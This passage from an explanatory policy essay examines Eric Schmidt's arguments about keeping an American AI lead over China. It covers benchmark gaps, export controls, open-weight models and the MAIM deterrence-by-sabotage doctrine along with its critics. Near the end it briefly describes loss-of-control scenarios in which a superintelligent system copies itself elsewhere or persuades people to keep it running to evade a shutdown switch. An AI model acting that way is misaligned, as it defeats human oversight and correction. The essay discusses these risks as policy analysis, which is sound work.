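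The 93-day gap for Kimi was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it will grow daily until a better open model appears. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, customers could use Kimi through its maker's own service from 23 October, which would make the gap 52 days. Raschka compares open and proprietary models, which is only a rough substitute for comparing China and the United States, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find cryptographic weaknesses, so the true American lead is probably longer than the public one.

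The choice of test matters as much. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found an average lag of four months on the group's general index in the first part of 2026, but about seven months on a test of visual reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had measured four to seven months for slightly older models, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can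 tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions that anyone can read.

The cybersecurity figure is the most useful one for considering Schmidt's warnings about misuse. It suggests that when a proprietary model gains a dangerous hacking skill, defenders have roughly half a year before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

### What he wanted Washington to do

Schmidt expected chip export controls to do the most to preserve the lead. They are appealing because officials can count chips and stop them at a border, which they cannot do with software. The controls may well have affected where the chips went. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Yet with seven times as much computing power, the United States has had a public lead of only about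 three months. Chinese companies can learn from published research and train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), and neither requires many smuggled chips. Supporters can reply that China might be level or ahead without the controls. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually end American leverage. The controls may matter more as AI takes over AI research, because the number of research agents a company can run depends on its chips.

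Agents and chips also need electricity, the subject of most of his 2025 testimony. He told the committee that companies were planning ten-gigawatt data centres, while an average American nuclear plant produces one gigawatt (R&D World). Another witness cited a projection that data centres would use up to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. Schmidt asked for new transmission lines, long-duration storage, advanced nuclear power and a national effort on fusion. New lines and power stations would be useful even if AI disappointed, so this is perhaps his safest recommendation. But fusion will take too long to help protect a lead measured in months. And if the demand forecasts prove too high, households could end up paying for the unused capacity.

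Schmidt told the House China committee in 2023 that Congress needed to fix the H-1B visa, which lets American companies hire skilled foreigners temporarily. He told the Stanford class that the top AI people come to the United States from India, and attracting them helps a country compete. Opponents worry about competition for American workers and about espionage, which was the subject of the hearing where he made the request. Recruiting skilled people also takes them away from allies. Schmidt called India "the big swing state" between the United States and China and said the United States should let it keep some of its best people.

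His support for American open-weight models is harder to reconcile with his warnings. In 2025 he told Congress that Western leadership in open-source AI was vital for speed and transparency, and asked for infrastructure to support it, with safeguards. Companies can run such models privately and cheaply, and no supplier can switch them off. If the best ones are Chinese, much of the world will build on Chinese technology, and the American ones are about three months behind, according to Raschka's figures. But AISI calls the danger of misuse "persistent and irreversible", according to The Decoder. In a controlled test in October 2026, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Firefox's makers already knew about the flaws, so these were not zero-day exploits, but users were just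 as exposed. Lambert (2026) reconsidered the dangers of open models that month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of serious vulnerabilities.

Schmidt did not explain what safeguards would still work once someone had downloaded a model. A developer could test a model for hacking and biological skills and withhold the weights if it scored too high, but the best American open model would then lag behind any Chinese rival that skipped the test. Money is another obstacle to open models. At Stanford, Schmidt predicted that Mistral, a French company he had invested in, would keep its next model closed because it needed the revenue.

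### Superhuman AI or everyday use

Schmidt's last proposal was to use existing AI more. In August 2025 he and Selina Xu, a technology researcher who works with him, argued in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley should fixate less on superhuman AI. They wrote that nobody knew how soon it would arrive, and that pursuing it was alienating the public and distracting companies from useful things they could already do. They thought China was concentrating on using AI across its economy and could pull ahead by doing so.

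Four months earlier, Schmidt had told Congress that AI more intelligent than humans could emerge within a decade and that "we need to get there first", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025). Both positions are about beating China, but they imply different kinds of competition. If the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive and lasting advantage, better factory software will not make up for coming second. Being three months behind at the frontier hardly matters if the benefits come mainly from millions of people using AI well, and in that case the argument against a six-month pause is much weaker.

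A government that does not know when superintelligence will come can sensibly fund frontier research and encourage everyday use at the same time, which partly resolves the tension. Schmidt had also argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that spring against a government crash programme to build superintelligence. But at Harvard that December he said he expected recursive self-improvement within four years, and someone who believes that has good reason to fixate on it. The article is better read as a change of emphasis than as part of a single consistent strategy.

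### Whether talk of a race makes AI less safe

Critics of this kind of talk argue that it helps create the race it describes. If American leaders keep saying they must win, Chinese leaders have more reason to speed up, and companies in both countries can treat every extra month of testing as an advantage for the other side. Schmidt had described much of this mechanism himself in April 2023, when he told the Australian Financial Review that companies might "rush to release without knowing what we're doing".

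In his 2025 testimony, Schmidt wanted the United States to "compete vigorously" with China while keeping channels open on shared dangers such as bioterrorism and accidental escalation. The Cold War offers some support for this approach, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while competing in almost everything else. But such talks do not settle what a company should do when a safety test would delay a release. Schmidt did not say how much of the lead he would give up for safety, and without such a figure, a company could use "stay ahead" to justify skipping any test.

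By current measurements, Anthropic's six-week training delay equals nearly half of the 93-day lead over Chinese laboratories in public models. That is a large loss, but a company could absorb it once, and the lead is probably larger if private models count. A company that wanted to delay every new model by six weeks would need its rivals, including the Chinese ones, to do the same.

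## Superintelligence Strategy and deterrence by sabotage

A country that slows its AI research for safety needs its rivals to slow down too, and Schmidt's advice about unplugging gave them no reason to. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he published with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, tries to give them one. It argues that states can keep one another from seizing sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

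### The strategies the paper rejects

*Superintelligence Strategy* first rejects three other approaches. One is a hands-off policy, which would put no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters oppose even compulsory tests for weapons-related abilities. They would sell chips to any buyer and let companies keep releasing the weights of advanced models, because they think AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the reverse is true of biological weapons and of cyberattacks on infrastructure, so they expect this policy to arm terrorists and hostile states. Their position is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's support for American open-weight models.

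A voluntary moratorium would stop AI development immediately or when tests found a dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that it would fail because armed forces want exactly those abilities. Without verification, each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret and would continue its own development.

This argument also applies to the unplugging rule that Schmidt had proposed on ABC less than three months earlier. If the United States unplugged its best system, it could no longer lose control of that system, which might be reason enough to do it. But it would have no assurance that China would do the same, and it would still be in danger if a Chinese project succeeded or ran out of control.

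*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Its disagreement with *Superintelligence Strategy* is partly about which game countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so neither can trust the other's promise to stop. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to stop as long as the other does, because a race risks war and loss of control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take loss of control seriously, so they have some reason to accept the more hopeful model. Each state would still have to know that the other had stopped, and a voluntary moratorium provides no way to check.

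In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. A state monopoly would avoid the need for trust, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the project would provoke the attack it was meant to make impossible. Satellites would easily spot the site, they say, and China would not wait for the United States to finish and dictate terms, or to lose control of what it had built.

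### How mutual sabotage would work

MAIM rests on the premise that one state's bid for strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over its rivals, endangers every other state. If the state keeps control of a superintelligent system, it might develop weapons that make other countries' nuclear arsenals useless. If it loses control, the system could threaten every country, including the one that built it. Rivals therefore have a reason to act before the project is complete. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that they also have the means, because frontier AI depends on huge datacentres that are hard to hide or protect. A government that expects sabotage has less to gain from starting such a project, so it holds back.

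The possible responses form an escalation ladder that runs from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on datacentres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The lower rungs give a government the chance to back down before anyone reaches the upper ones.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe this standoff already exists in outline, and they propose ways to make it less dangerous. Governments would tell one another which projects would provoke an attack. Companies would build datacentres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Inspectors, perhaps with the help of AI, would distinguish a threatening project from a datacentre that only runs a chatbot. States might also agree on joint off-switches, so that more than one government could shut a project down. Fortifying datacentres could look like preparation for a bid for dominance, so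 each country would have to leave some of its most valuable property exposed to attack.

Deterrence does little to restrain terrorists, so "Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced chips and keep them from dangerous buyers, companies would protect model weights from theft, and developers would build safeguards into their models. To improve competitiveness, the paper recommends that the United States adopt AI in its armed forces and make more chips at home, because the country depends heavily on factories in Taiwan.

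"Superintelligence Strategy" aims for a slow intelligence recursion that several states supervise together. It sets a threshold of three in a million for the risk of losing control. Arthur Compton, a leading physicist on the Manhattan Project, reportedly applied the same limit to the chance that an atomic explosion would destroy the earth. The paper warns that states in a race might accept a risk of 10% or more, which is over 30,000 times the threshold. Nobody can yet measure the risk of losing control that precisely, so the threshold is more a statement of how careful to be than a usable test. Still, the gap between the two risks helps explain why the paper accepts some risk of conflict over sabotage.

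### Whether rivals could see a project

Successful sabotage depends heavily on detection, as an example with invented numbers, not taken from the paper, shows. Suppose a rival detects a project with probability *d* and then disables it with probability *s*. The project survives with probability 1 − *ds*. If both probabilities are 0.9, it survives 19% of the time. If secrecy lowers *d* to 0.5, survival rises to 55%, even though *s* is unchanged. Even a rival certain to disable whatever it found could not then push survival below 50%. Three independent attempts would reduce the project's chance of survival to 17%, but the attempts might not be independent, because whatever hides a site from one could hide it from all three.

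Jason Ross Arnold doubts that detection would be reliable. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that chips and datacentres are poor measures of progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials partly for this reason. Breakthroughs may also come faster than spies can report them, and the research is spread across many companies and sites. Spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its technology. A government could therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a datacentre that China had built for ordinary cloud computing.

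Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answer several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it only partly answers Arnold, because a false alarm will do more damage if a government has prepared to strike on warning. Inspections would help, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but the United States and China would first have to agree to them.

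Events in 2026 support Arnold on one point, since no satellite picture of a datacentre would have revealed that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI could find cryptographic weaknesses. Companies can make their progress easier for rivals to judge, as OpenAI did when it published how many research tasks its agents could complete. But a company secretly pursuing superintelligence would have strong reason to stop publishing such figures.

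### Deciding when to strike

Even a government with excellent spies would have to know what to look for, and AI improves in small steps that are harder to recognize than a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, describe this as a salami-slicing problem, in which a state that advances in small enough steps never gives its rival a clear reason to attack.

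Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. David Abecassis, giving his own view in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, thinks this is too late because such research might produce a decisive advantage before a rival could identify it and respond. He also finds the plan circular, because states are meant to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but need those inspections to know when sabotage is justified.

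Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. The example shows that red lines need not always be precise, but it applies less well to AI. Everyone notices a blackout, while full automation may be only the last stage of a long trend. OpenAI's research agents improved quickly during 2026, but there was no obvious moment for China to object.

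Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. That would give a rival time to act, but nobody has observed such a transition. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that deterrence can begin with espionage and add inspections later. This avoids the circularity Abecassis described, but it relies on the spies whose abilities Arnold doubts.

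### Whether delay is enough

Sabotage may slow a project without stopping it. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of its potential targets. AI developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model and spread their work over many sites. In war games he had seen, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going.

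Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, made a related objection within days of the paper's release. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they argued that a state loses roughly as much by halting its AI programme as it would if the programme were attacked. The illustration above strengthens their point, because in it a state that gives up has no chance of dominance, while one that carries on under near-perfect surveillance still has a 19% chance. An ambitious government might as well try unless the attempt brings further punishment.

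Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push states towards safer ones. A state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions. Their reply answers the complaint about delay well, because sabotage that delayed the leader by six months could erase a lead as short as the current American one.

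Their claim that no state would persist if it foresaw the full response is less persuasive, because that response includes escalation beyond the AI project itself. Abecassis had predicted that if damaging the project is not enough, the threat has to extend to other things a country values, which makes war more likely.

### Escalation and the nuclear comparison

Rehman and colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Mazarr, who returned to the subject in early 2026, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an attacker might be deterred, because the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack.

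The criticisms that nobody would carry out the threat and that it is on a hair trigger could each be right at different times. Leaders might dismiss the threat while AI looked like ordinary commerce, then act on thin evidence once they were frightened. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe something like this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over apparently harmless research, but think it could happen, especially if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself at great speed. They compare the risk to the one the United States ran in the Cuban missile crisis.

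Hendrycks and Khoja regard the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor and sabotage as self-defence. They expect opinion to adapt, as it did to MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right that superintelligence would provoke conflict even without a written doctrine, but that does not mean the doctrine makes conflict less likely. Agreed thresholds and a gradual ladder could plausibly help two governments that talk to each other. These measures would do less to restrain Russia, which has little advanced AI to lose, and Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country in that position might prefer preventive war.

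The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name MAIM suggests. Mazarr argues that it turns MAD upside down, because Cold War peace depended on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, and MAIM depends on striking first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the nuclear case into a formula. A first strike becomes worthwhile only when the prize reaches

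*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage if that fails, and *I* is the cost of acting. Take *I* as 1 and *D* as 100, again with invented numbers. If the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth 102. If the chance is 1%, it must be worth 10,000. Well-protected arsenals therefore make a first strike unattractive at almost any prize. In a race to AGI, according to the same analysis, the loser has no comparable second strike, because the winner dominates it in every field.

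Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM never depended on retaliation. They argue that a state would attack a rival's project before it succeeds, as in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and that the arrangement only has to hold for some years. This answers the objection that MAIM lacks a second strike. But it also makes the comparison with MAD much less reassuring, and Iran, unlike China, could not respond with nuclear weapons.

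### What governments and researchers have done with the idea

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have adopted MAIM. Mazarr wrote that American officials assumed the United States was ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which defeat was not imminent. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suits a race better than mutual restraint. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

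*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, ranks a national AI deterrence strategy tenth in importance and says it would fill "a significant gap in U.S. strategy". The proposed strategy would threaten sanctions and other penalties against states that steal or sabotage American AI, and so would discourage the sabotage on which MAIM relies.

Part of the disagreement is about whether states would behave as *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would act severely enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. The figures are personal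 guesses, but they show that the whole sequence can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is.

Patell and Guest also criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that states cannot trust one another with superintelligence. They suggest instead that the United States commit not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. It might, for example, write respect for foreign sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow. They admit that a government with overwhelming power may lose its incentive to keep a promise, and that a later government may never have shared the intention behind it. But they think such commitments could still calm a rival unsure whether the United States would achieve dominance.

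Mazarr proposes a Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and both stay close to the frontier. The United States would also disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends resilience over trying to control the pace of AI. This approach is close to the opposite of MAIM, under which a well-protected datacentre counts as a provocation.

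The better approach depends largely on how fast AI improves. If superintelligence arrives unevenly through many small steps, as Mazarr expects, no state may ever have a lead large enough to justify bombing. If it arrives within days of the first automated research, sabotage will come too late. MAIM fits the cases in between, where one state could gain a decisive lead but its rivals would have time to notice and stop it.

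### Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned on X that superintelligence was arriving soon. His post followed one by Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee, who had shared a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, written with the company's model Claude. Wang said he found it hard to imagine that people could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He called it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable and urged the industry to leave its default path.

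In a follow-up, Wang cited a proposal by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that all laboratories should devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people and not to self-improvement. This would slow the recursive self-improvement that Wang and his co-authors feared, but it depends on every company's goodwill. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) had rejected a voluntary moratorium because rivals could not trust one another to observe it.

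A Democrat and a Republican in Congress have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems in an emergency. This would turn part of Schmidt's advice into law. Rendall and colleagues warn that such a switch would have to work before a system became superintelligent, because afterwards the system could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would limit development itself. Neither bill would by itself stop a Chinese project. In September, according to Giella, Representative Yassamin Ansari and 40 colleagues called on Trump to lead international efforts on AI safety.
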